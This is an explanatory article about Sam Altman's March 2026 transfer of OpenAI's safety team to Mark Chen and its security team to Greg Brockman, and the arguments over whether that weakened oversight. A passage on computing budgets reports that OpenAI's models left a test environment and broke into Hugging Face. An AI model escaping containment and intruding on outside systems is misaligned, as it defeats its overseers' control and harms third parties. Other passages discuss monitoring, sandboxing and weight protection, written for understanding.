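# Sam Altman's handover of OpenAI's safety and security teams in March 2026

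## Who ran safety and security at OpenAI before March 2026

On 24 March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that he had given up direct oversight of the company's safety and security teams, The Information reported. Safety moved to the research organisation under Mark Chen, and security moved to the scaling organisation under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The change was meant to let Altman concentrate on supply chains, datacenters and raising capital.

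A safety team at an AI company studies the harm a model could do after release. Before a launch, for example, its staff may try to get the model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, a kind of testing called red teaming. If they succeed, they can retrain the model or add a filter, and the company describes the tests in a public report called a system card. Miles Brundage wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that the teams he led there started OpenAI's programme of red teaming by outsiders and drove its first several system cards. OpenAI now does this work mainly in Safety Systems, which tests models for dangerous abilities and behaviour and builds safeguards against misuse. Alignment, a related field, is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend.

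The security team protects OpenAI's models, code, data and computers from theft, intrusion and leaks. One task specific to AI is stopping an intruder or a disloyal employee from copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and try to remove any safeguards the safety team built into it.

Direct oversight means having the head of a team report to you. A chief executive who gives it up can still overrule anyone, but someone else hears the team's complaints first and argues for its budget. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to an organisation chart from The Information, and in a company that size most teams report to the chief executive through someone else. A safety research team's budget is mostly computing power, and the fate of OpenAI's best-known safety team depended on who could ask for it.

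### The safety teams from 2023 to February 2026

OpenAI announced that team, Superalignment, in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said that existing training methods relied on humans to judge a model's behaviour, and that humans would not be able to judge such systems reliably. The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and then use vast amounts of computing power ("compute") to let it carry the work further. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The company promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

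The Superalignment team lasted ten months. Jeremy Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, for Fortune, that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never got anything close to 20%. OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between, but OpenAI routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

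Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how one reads it. The 20% referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and one of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20% of that compute each year, 5% each year, or small amounts until the fourth year, when most of it would arrive. The pledge was also for work on superintelligence alignment in general, to which OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute", and not for the Superalignment team alone. On the most generous reading, the company still had three years to provide the compute when it closed the team. That reading does not explain the refused requests, though, and the team was poorly placed to insist on its share when it could not find out how much to expect.

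Sutskever sat on OpenAI's board and voted in November 2023 to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute then got worse because the team had lost the only member with enough standing to win an argument over chips. Another source said the problem dated from the team's beginnings. If that source is right, the team could not get what it wanted even with a co-founder on the board, and senior backing mattered less than the other sources supposed.

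Sutskever formally left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. In posts on X, Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had at times struggled to get compute. This is the best-known criticism of OpenAI's safety work by someone who ran part of it, and Kahn's sources support the claim about compute. Leike ended by urging the colleagues he was leaving to act with "the gravitas appropriate for what you’re doing" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

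OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Altman and Brockman came closest to giving a public reason when they thanked Leike and described an approach that relied more on testing the models then in development than on theory about future ones. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". On that view, a separate team for a distant problem makes little sense, and its researchers should work with the people who build the models.

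Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Sharon Goldman in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had also left by August 2024. That is one former employee's count, and Kokotajlo had himself quit after losing trust in the company's leadership. It is hard to tell whether those who left quietly shared his distrust, because until May 2024 OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements under which criticising the company could cost them their vested equity. Altman said he had not known of the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it.

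The AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when Brundage left. His job was to advise executives and the board on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's name for the human-level AI it aims to build. He said that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this.

Brundage's reasons for leaving were much milder than Leike's. He wanted to be independent, felt he had already told the leadership what the gaps were, and thought OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much", although he considered some limits reasonable and had helped to write them. He also praised the company's growing investment in safety. His economists moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest of the staff moved to other teams. Fortune (2024) noted that he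 did not specify which teams, and he gave no reason for splitting up the group.

The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in late 2023, assessed whether a new model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The rules for these assessments are in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published method for measuring severe risks and deciding whether a model may be released. In July 2024 the company moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning without announcing it publicly. A former senior employee told the newsletter Obsolete that for a time nobody in a safety job at the company except Mądry had been "empowered at all".

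His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, held the post for less than a year. In April 2025 Candela wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a team working on healthcare applications, because years of management had kept him from hands-on work. He voiced no complaint about safety. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had put all safety governance under a Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal for a one-year term, and had divided the rest of the preparedness work among several teams. The rotating chair was meant to combine continuity with fresh views.

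OpenAI still needed a head of Preparedness under that arrangement, and in December 2025 Altman was advertising for one. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that models were "starting to present some real challenges" and named cyberattacks, biological capabilities and systems able to improve themselves. By then Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's safety research on mental health, had also left. Gizmodo includes her in its timeline of such departures.

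Mission Alignment, which OpenAI disbanded in early 2026, is often counted with these teams, mostly because of its name. Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that Achiam would become "chief futurist". Lucas Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, took the team for the company's alignment research unit. The website Ftrain quotes a version of the same TechCrunch article with a different opening, which gives the team's purpose as explaining OpenAI's mission to employees and the public.

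The second description fits the other evidence better. A speaker biography from OpenAI (2026) describes Achiam's work as "defining and evangelizing the mission", and the alignment researchers were a separate group. Data Phoenix says the team also checked that the company's internal operations were consistent with its mission. Losing a small group that could remind OpenAI of its purpose was a real loss, but the group did not do technical safety research.

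OpenAI's spokesperson attributed the closure to routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company and said the staff were doing similar work elsewhere. Achiam wrote in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* that his new job would serve the same mission by studying how the world will change in response to AI. He did not discuss why OpenAI had closed his old team.

### What Altman kept for himself in May 2025

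While these teams came and went, Safety Systems reported to Altman. The clearest evidence is a message he sent to staff on 7 May 2025, which OpenAI (2025) published the same day. It announced that Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart and sat on OpenAI's board, would become CEO of Applications. She would report to Altman and take over the business and operational teams that bring OpenAI's research to its users.

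Altman then said that, besides supporting Simo, he would give more of his attention to Research, Compute and Safety Systems, which would "continue to report directly to me". The word "continue" shows that these groups already reported to him before the message. Altman linked this arrangement to building superintelligence safely and with the infrastructure it required.

Elsewhere in the message he described Research, Compute and Applications as OpenAI's three pillars, leaving out Safety Systems. He could easily have placed it inside Research, since he had made Chen Chief Research Officer two months before, with a remit that OpenAI (2025) described as pushing the frontier "in capability and safety". Instead, he kept it separate and had it report to him. He had left the board's Safety and Security Committee the previous September, so this reporting line was his most direct remaining tie to the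 work.

When Altman handed over the consumer business in 2025, he said he would give more attention to safety. He reversed this ten months later in the March 2026 memo, handing over safety to give more attention to money and datacenters. But he had only stated an intention in 2025, and there is little public evidence of how often he met the head of Safety Systems after that message or what he decided when he did, so nobody outside the company can say how much attention safety lost.

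### The heads of safety and security in early 2026

Johannes Heidecke ran Safety Systems. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, he joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over the organisation in 2024, when Lilian Weng left. He stayed until July 2026. He probably reported to Altman, because Altman's message covers the organisation Heidecke led, and press coverage of Simo's new role listed Heidecke among the people expected to report to Altman.

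It is much less clear who ran security. Matt Knight joined in 2020 as OpenAI's first security hire and built the department. Altman named him chief information security officer in 2024, in a post on X that said Knight had in effect done the job for a long time. The Mainstream's *OpenAI promotes Matthew Knight to the position of CISO* reported that he had by then been head of security for almost four years and was also responsible for IT and privacy engineering. Soon afterwards Dane Stuckey arrived from the data-analysis company Palantir with the same title. Stuckey said he would work alongside Knight. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* still called Knight head of security, while Maginative's *Former Palantir CISO Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI* described the two as sharing the post of CISO.

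Knight resigned on 26 January 2026, eight weeks before the memo. He said he had finished what he was working on and the moment seemed right, as OpenAI had launched Aardvark, a system that uses AI to help defend software. Storyboard18 (2026) reported that he expressed confidence in the security organisation under new leadership, and that Altman thanked him for building a world-class team. AI CERTs, a certification company whose account is less detailed than the others, noted that OpenAI had named no formal successor. Stuckey, who already held the title, is the most likely person to have run security in February and March.

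The May 2025 message also doesn't settle whether the head of security reported to Altman. Both the message and the press's list of his expected direct reports include Safety Systems but not security. Security may have come under Compute, or under another executive, for part of that time. The main evidence that it reported to Altman is The Information's account of the memo, in which he "relinquished direct oversight" of both teams. This implies that he oversaw security before the handover, but not for how long. He may have taken it on only after Knight resigned.

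## What Altman changed on 24 March 2026

The phrase "relinquished direct oversight" is not Altman's but comes from Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati's account of the memo in The Information. The other first-hand report is Alex Heath's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026), written for the newsletter Sources after he spent part of a day at OpenAI's headquarters. No full copy of the memo appears to be public. Parekh's *AI*, a newsletter post about the changes, quotes The Information's article at length, and most of the detail comes from there.

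### What Altman wrote and what others added

Altman said he wanted to focus on "building datacenters at unprecedented scale". OpenAI had finished pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a model codenamed Spud. He expected a "very strong model" in "a few weeks" that could "really accelerate the economy", and added that things were "moving faster than many of us expected".

None of these quotations is about safety or security, so the handover is known only from the reporters' paraphrases. Heath and The Information agree on where each team went and on Altman's reason, so the basic facts are fairly certain. The timing is slightly less certain. The Information wrote that Altman had "moved" the safety team but that the security team "will move", so the security team may have moved somewhat later. The paraphrases are too short to show whether Altman explained why safety belonged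 in research, or whether he planned to keep meeting the head of safety. He may have covered both in unpublished parts of the memo.

Some later writers attributed words to Altman that he is not known to have written. SiliconSnark's satirical *Sam Altman Delegated AI Safety to Go Build Datacenters* (2026) quotes his message as saying "raising money, supply chains and building data centers at a massive scale". The Information quoted only the part about datacenters, with "unprecedented" where SiliconSnark has "massive". Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* describes a critical reading of events in which Altman "explicitly deprioritized oversight". He did hand oversight to other people, but he does not explicitly say in the public quotations that it mattered less.

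Other outlets barely mentioned the handover. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* covers Spud, Sora and the new name for the product organisation, but does not mention safety. Field (2026), in a Verge article also titled *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, listed the day's news as the end of the video app, the end of a deal with Disney, more money from investors and a change in "the role of a high-level executive".

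There is very little public evidence of how OpenAI's staff reacted. The only reply Parekh reproduces is a Slack post about Sora by its head, Bill Peebles.

### The new reporting lines

Reporters did not define "the safety team" that Altman moved under Mark Chen, but it was most likely Safety Systems.

Chen had been Chief Research Officer for a year. When Altman announced the appointment on 24 March 2025, in OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), he wrote that Chen would "drive scientific progress" and tie research closely to product development, so that discoveries became products faster. Safety was already formally one of Chen's responsibilities. After the memo, he managed both the researchers who develop OpenAI's models and the staff who test them.

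Some commentary got Chen's title wrong, because "CRO" can also stand for chief risk officer. SiliconSnark called him "OpenAI's Chief Risk Officer", compared him to a banker deciding how much subprime mortgage exposure to take on, and concluded that OpenAI had reframed safety as a liability concern. That conclusion depends on the wrong title. Intelligibberish gave the right title but made the same argument, writing that a CRO "traditionally manages downside exposure rather than actively preventing problems".

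The mistake also misdirects the criticism, because a real chief risk officer would have given OpenAI's safety team more distance from the model builders than Chen could. At a bank, the chief risk officer normally works apart from the people who make the loans and trades, so that someone without a stake in a deal can object to it. Intelligibberish also complained that safety now sat below research instead of being independent. That complaint does not depend on the title and still needs an answer.

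The security team went to Greg Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 after serving as the first chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Brockman took several months' leave from August 2024, and soon after returning he set up a group called Scaling. In *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025), he said it combined the deep learning engineers from OpenAI's research and product sides. Its job was to make sure OpenAI had enough computing power and got the most out of it, both for training new models and for running ChatGPT.

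Brockman was also the executive in charge of OpenAI's datacenter programme in late 2025. Peter Hoeschele, who then led Stargate, the company's project to build giant computing sites, reported to him. It is less clear how much of this Brockman managed day to day by March 2026. According to The Information's organisation chart, updated two days after the memo, he spent most of his time writing code.

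Before the change, an anonymous former employee told Goldman that when something moves too slowly, Brockman will "take it into his own hands and work around people if necessary". This is one person's opinion, but it is relevant to Brockman's new responsibility because a security team often has to slow engineers down, for instance by limiting who can copy a model's weights.

Altman mostly just renamed the product organisation. Fidji Simo's title changed from CEO of Applications to CEO of "AGI Deployment". The week before, OpenAI had told employees that it would combine ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its web browser Atlas in one desktop application, and this work fell to Simo's organisation. Heath described her area as "essentially everything else", meaning whatever Altman had not given to Chen or Brockman or kept for himself. The new name suggests that OpenAI expected to sell human-level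 AI before long, but the reports do not show that Altman claimed to have built it. Simo went on medical leave less than two weeks after taking the new post, and Brockman took over product in her absence, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026).

Altman stayed one step above both teams he handed over. The Information's chart confirms that Brockman reported to him, but the evidence for Chen is older. Heath's *The power shift inside OpenAI* (2025), written for The Verge in August, listed Chen among the people expected to report to Altman once Simo started, along with Brockman, the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the head of consumer hardware Peter Welinder, and the head of safety Johannes Heidecke. No report suggests that Chen's position had changed by March, so he probably still reported to Altman.

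| Organisation | Before the memo | After the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Reported to Altman | Reported to Chen, who probably reported to Altman |
| Security | Reported to Altman, though it is unclear for how long | Reported to Brockman, who reported to Altman |
| Product | Simo ran it as Applications and reported to Altman | Simo ran it as AGI Deployment and, as far as the reports show, still reported to Altman |

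According to Heath's list from August, the head of safety had the same access to Altman as the two most senior people in research. Under the memo, the head of safety lost that access, while research kept it.

### An objection to a launch, before and after the memo

An invented example shows what the extra step could do. Suppose that ten days before a launch, a tester in Safety Systems finds that in a long conversation, the new model will give effective help with breaking into a hospital's computers. The planned filter stops seven in ten attempts. The tester wants to postpone the launch by three weeks and retrain the model.

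Under the old reporting line, the tester's objection goes to a team leader, then to Heidecke, then to Altman. Heidecke is responsible for safety but not for how quickly the model improves, so the objection passes only through people whose job is safety until it reaches Altman, who is responsible for both and is the last person in the line. If Chen wants to launch on time, he has to argue for that in front of Altman, who can hear Heidecke's side directly from Heidecke.

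Under the new reporting line, Heidecke tells Chen. His objection now reaches someone responsible for the model's progress one step earlier, and Chen can settle it without escalating it. Chen might well agree to the three weeks, and because he runs research, he can order the retraining himself, which Heidecke could not. But he might also decide that the filter is good enough, and then Altman may never learn of the objection or may hear only Chen's version of it. Heidecke can still go to Altman, but he has to bypass his own manager.

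The example leaves out other routes for an objection, such as the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The old arrangement wasn't neutral either, because a head of safety who took a complaint to Altman was taking it to someone with as much at stake in a successful launch as anyone at the company.

The memo changed Heidecke's boss, but there is no public sign that it changed his staff or his duties.

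### Altman's reasons and the sums involved

Altman had complained about his workload for months before he decided to concentrate on capital, supply chains and datacenters. In August 2025 he told Heath that OpenAI had become a consumer technology company, an infrastructure project, a research lab and a collection of new ventures such as robots and devices. "I can't run four companies," he said, and questioned whether he could run one.

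OpenAI had announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026), and was still adding to that total in the week of the memo. On 31 March, seven days after Altman wrote to staff, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed the round with $122 billion in committed capital, at a valuation of $852 billion.

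Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in the round, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). But $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without that $35 billion, the round came to $87 billion.

OpenAI could spend the $87 billion in unconditional money on computing alone in less than two years. Brockman testified on 5 May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that it expected to spend $50 billion on computing power that year (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026). Revenue would help, but in March OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, which is about half of what it planned to spend on computing.

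The company also expected its computing costs to keep rising. In February a source told Reuters that OpenAI aimed to spend a total of about $600 billion on computing through 2030 (CGTN, 2026). If it spent $50 billion of that in 2026, it would spend an average of nearly $140 billion in each of the remaining four years.

Altman had given a much larger figure in 2025, when he said OpenAI was committed to spending $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, which would use as much electricity as roughly 25 million American homes. The two totals cover different periods, so OpenAI had not necessarily cut its plans by more than half. On either figure, OpenAI needed far more money than it had just raised, and investors on this scale usually want to deal with the chief executive.

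The other two items on Altman's list are vaguer. The Information noted that he did not explain what he meant by supply chains, though OpenAI was designing its own server chips and had discussed deals for power. OpenAI's funding announcement gives some idea of how many suppliers it had to manage. It was renting computers through Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google, and using or developing chips with several more companies.

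"Building datacenters" was also a loose description of the plan. The Information reported that OpenAI had decided to rent more servers from the big cloud companies instead of building its own sites, and had put new leaders in charge of Stargate. Much of the work was therefore negotiation and finance, with other companies doing more of the construction. Altman's reason could still be true, because renting on this scale takes long contracts and a great deal of money.

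Computing power was also short inside OpenAI, which explains most of the rest of the memo. Altman told staff that the company would close its Sora video app and the programming interface that let other companies use it, and that this would free capacity to run Spud. He also dropped the plan to put video generation into ChatGPT and moved Sora's researchers to long-term work on simulating the physical world, especially for robotics. Employees had complained that Sora was using computers they needed to compete with Anthropic and Google. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power.

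The closure ended a planned $1 billion investment by Disney, which had agreed in December to license its characters for Sora. The Information attributes the Disney news to a person familiar with the situation, not to the memo.

All this makes it plausible that Altman wanted fewer people reporting to him, but it is less clear why he handed off safety and security in particular. SiliconSnark complained jokingly that he had handed off safety and "Not product. Not partnerships. Not even engineering." The complaint about product is unfair, because Simo had been running product since 2025 and Altman had little of it left to hand off. But he had other direct reports, including the head of consumer hardware, and the public parts of the memo don't explain why he chose safety over hardware.

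A shortage of time also doesn't explain where the two teams went. Altman could have hired a senior executive to run both and report to him, which would also have left him with fewer direct reports, or he could have put them under the general counsel. He chose the executive responsible for improving the models and the one responsible for keeping the computers in use. The alternatives would have freed just as much of his time, so any case for that choice has to rest on how safety and security work is done.

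## The case for placing safety under research and security under scaling

In July 2026, more than three months after the memo, Mark Chen gave the fullest public explanation for putting safety under research. That month, Johannes Heidecke resigned and OpenAI rearranged its safety teams again. "It’s important that our safety work is integrated with frontier-model development," Chen told WIRED (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*). He wanted safety to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* paraphrased this as including safety in those decisions from the start, rather than using it as a final checkpoint before launch.

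Chen gave a more practical reason in a staff memo that Zeff saw. OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". A separate team can inspect a finished model if it has months to do so. When the next model arrives sooner, that team has less time and the researchers have already moved on.

Chen was defending the July arrangement, so his words can't show what Altman was thinking in March. But Altman and Brockman had already appealed to the same idea when they closed Superalignment in 2024. Chen had also made a similar point about research in general seven weeks before he took over safety, telling the Financial Times that combining research with real-world use helped OpenAI's science by "speeding up feedback, learning cycles, and rigor", according to TechBriefly (2026).

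### Shaping a model during training

After pretraining, a large model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks and the training software rewards the attempts that score well. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during this training. Safety staff who can test the checkpoints may find bad behavior while the researchers can still change the tasks or the rewards.

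If the tester in the invented hospital example had tried the same conversation on a checkpoint two months earlier, the researchers might have fixed the problem during the training run, with no launch date to argue about. The most attractive part of the case for integration is that it makes many safety fixes easy enough that nobody needs the authority to force them through.

Alignment researchers also need the newest models for their own work. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that to make enough progress on alignment, "we will need AIs to iterate alongside us", and the best models for this are usually unreleased. Testing only at the end can also miss problems that show up when people use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing tests missed but staff noticed during limited internal use. The company responded with new tests,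 further training and closer monitoring.

None of this strictly requires safety staff to report to the head of research. Altman could have ordered the researchers to share every checkpoint with Heidecke. In November 2026 OpenAI even began admitting outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which study AI models. But OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for the scope of the work, a secure site, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Colleagues in one organisation can skip most of that, so a shared boss makes access easier.

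The argument about computing power is weaker. A team inside research draws on the pool of chips that Chen divides up, while a separate team has to ask for a share. Superalignment's refused requests seem to support the argument, but Fortune (2024) reported that the vice president of research delivered those refusals. The head of research can just as easily deny chips to a safety team that reports to him.

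Some of Chen's researchers were already complaining about resources before safety joined them. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, a Financial Times report from February 2026, quotes a person familiar with OpenAI's research plans who said that outside the central teams, work "becomes increasingly political". TechBriefly says OpenAI denied or scaled back funding requests from researchers on projects other than language models. Chen told the Financial Times that OpenAI was still committed to long-term research. If the complaints were fair, joining research helps a safety team only when Chen treats that team as central.

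A better sign came by August 2026, when safety monitoring was adding about 20% to the computing OpenAI used in development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. When monitoring is part of a training run, the run's budget covers it, and safety staff don't have to ask for funding every quarter. But the new reporting line may have had little to do with this. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that breach was reason enough to spend more on monitoring.

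Safety tests built into training are the best practical reason for safety and research teams to work side by side. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under one of the guidelines, training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. A separate safety team could ask for an automatic pause, but the engineers who run the training software have to build it in.

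Bringing the tests so close to the training is risky. If researchers keep adjusting a model until it passes a test, a good score may stop predicting how the model behaves elsewhere. Someone therefore has to keep some tests away from the people who train the model. That is harder to guarantee when the testers and the trainers both report to one person with a launch date to meet.

Supporters also expect engineers to act on a finding faster when it comes from a colleague. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), whose headline claim OpenAI disputes, presents this argument fairly. A central risk team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, because the people who write the assessments are not those closest to the models. An engineer who finds a flaw in the training data can fix it. But this assumes that engineers will look hard for problems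 in their own work and report those that would take weeks to fix.

### The 2024 defence of merged teams

People outside OpenAI had made much the same argument two years earlier. In late May 2024, after OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its broader research organisation, Aaron Holmes wrote in The Information that the move might be a good idea. Multiple AI safety experts told him that "roping off" the team from the rest of research "might have been a problem all along", partly because it could create an us-versus-them dynamic. Researchers who see the safety team as opponents may stop telling it about problems, which would make its independence of little use.

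The experts were unnamed and their criticism was cautious, but it is still useful evidence because people who work on AI safety had no obvious reason to excuse OpenAI, especially at a bad time for its reputation. Holmes also thought critics had good reason to be sceptical, since the new structure appeared to put more power directly under Altman. In 2026 critics had the opposite worry, that Altman was giving up too much of his responsibility for safety.

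The experts were also talking about a different kind of team. A research team such as Superalignment benefits from working with the people who train models, whereas part of Safety Systems' job is to inspect them. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, explained the difference at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, he said that the alignment team helps train models, while Safety Systems works on guardrails and evaluations.

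OpenAI had therefore probably gained much of the benefit of integration in 2024, when its alignment researchers joined the wider research organisation. The March change also brought in the staff who inspect models. Early access can improve their work too, but they are valuable partly because they judge models they did not build.

### Designing security into the computers

Neither Altman nor Brockman appears to have explained in public why security belongs under scaling, but there is a good argument for it based on how models are trained. Model weights are files, and during a training run they are spread across thousands of chips. Researchers need to read them, copy them and move them between sites. A security team has to protect the weights during training as well as after it, because a thief could steal a valuable checkpoint months before launch.

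OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists the protections the company uses, including encrypting weights in storage and in transit, requiring several people to approve access, keeping detailed logs, and running models in sandboxes (closed environments with restricted outside connections). Most of these are features of the computing system. Engineers who design them in from the start can choose hardware and software that encrypt data without slowing training too much. They may have to interrupt a training run or rebuild part of the system if the security team asks for these protections later.

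OpenAI wrote that it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 while it "further hardened and red-teamed our research environments" and extended its monitoring. The people protecting those environments and the people training models in them were working on the same machines, and neither group could finish its job without the other. Having one executive over both groups should make such work easier to schedule.

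But the argument covers only part of a security team's work, which also includes screening staff, watching for disloyal employees and protecting customer data. The people who build a computing cluster have no special skill at these tasks. The framework assigns legal responsibility to two OpenAI companies and lets the chief information security officer, among others, propose changes to the rules, but it doesn't specify which executive has the final decision if a security control would slow training. In practice, such a dispute would now go to Brockman.

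### Whether a technical executive would pay closer attention

A chief executive who is raising tens of billions of dollars may be a poor supervisor for a safety team, because he may know little about its work even if the head of safety reports to him directly. Someone who follows the training runs every day can ask why a test score changed, notice that a team has skipped a check, and answer a question the same afternoon. Chen's point about shorter release cycles strengthens this argument, because more releases mean more decisions that can't wait until Altman is available.

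This assumes the new supervisor has the time. Chen ran the whole research organisation, and by July he had put Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, between himself and the safety teams. Glaese was a technical leader with a narrower job, so her appointment fits the idea that safety needs a specialist's daily attention. It also suggests Chen was too busy to give it himself.

Brockman had even less time. In July he permanently took over the product job he had been covering for Fidji Simo and added go-to-market strategy, as Zeff reported, and in August he announced a change in the leadership of the revenue organisation, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Altman may not have foreseen any of this in March. But by the summer the company's security team reported to someone also responsible for its computers, its products and much of how it sold them. The argument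 from attention still supports Altman's decision to hand security over, but it is hard to use it to support giving security to Brockman.

### Whether an executive who needs speed can protect safety

Chen is responsible for improving OpenAI's models quickly, and Brockman for keeping its computers productive. Their main jobs would be easier if safety and security staff asked for less. Supporters can fairly answer that Altman had the same conflict. They can also say that OpenAI had good reasons to reorganise. Gizmodo suggested in July that where safety checks are needed may keep changing in such a young industry, and noted that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

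Safety is often part of making a good model. Customers don't want a coding agent that ignores instructions or deletes their files, so Chen has a strong reason to fix one that does. But customers give him little reason to prevent rare and extreme misuse. If a model would help one user in ten million make a pathogen, almost no customer would notice, while a filter that refuses legitimate biology questions would annoy thousands. An executive who wants a fast and popular launch therefore has a reason to accept a weaker filter.

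OpenAI could change what it rewards, and its September 2026 guidelines partly do this. Bu reports that they make the senior leaders of a training run directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that this counts in their performance reviews. Someone from another team must write a dissent report looking for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

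These rules are the strongest reply to the objection about speed, because they give a research executive a personal reason to care about safety and give other people the power to stop him. OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them, six months after the March change. Their effect will depend on how much a safety failure hurts a research leader compared with a late model. The head of safety may also find it hard to use the veto, because since July that role has reported to a vice president of research, who may want the run to continue.

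Integration also depends on safety staff being willing to speak up. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to its oversight bodies. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that until that month staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. This is good evidence for integration, because it comes from people with a grievance and covers the first six months under Chen. But they also wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Their letter is one side of a dispute about why OpenAI fired them. If they are right about the fear, safety staff may still see problems early in training but not report them.

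## The case that the change weakened safety

There are two separate arguments that the handover weakened safety at OpenAI. The first is that a head of safety who reports to the executive responsible for building models has less power to stop one, even if Altman cares deeply about safety. The second is that, even if Chen is an excellent supervisor, Altman's decision to give away safety while keeping fundraising and datacenters suggests he thought safety mattered less.

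### Reactions in March and April 2026

Few people made either argument at the time. No named OpenAI employee, current or former, appears to have commented publicly on the handover between 24 March and mid-April 2026. Those who did comment mostly ran small newsletters and blogs, and they offered opinions rather than new facts about the memo.

One of the earliest reactions, The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to March 25, 2026* (2026), cheerfully presented the handover as one of several steps to "clear the runway" for Spud. On 26 March, SiliconSnark joked that a chief executive who wanted to signal his priorities could attend "at least one safety meeting per quarter".

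By 27 March, Natural 20's *OpenAI Is Betting Everything on One Model* had called the timing "worth noting" because Altman was stepping back just before Spud's release. The concern is reasonable, since a head of safety is most likely to need a decision from the CEO in the weeks before a launch. Intelligibberish, online by 3 April, was more critical and objected to placing safety below research.

In an undated post, the newsletter Techzip said the handover "signals where leadership attention is actually going". The blogger Carlos KiK, in another undated post, *Sam Altman Stopped Overseeing AI Safety. He Is Building Datacenters Instead*, thought Altman was "kinda right" to put datacenters first, since better AI still needed far more hardware, but also found this scary.

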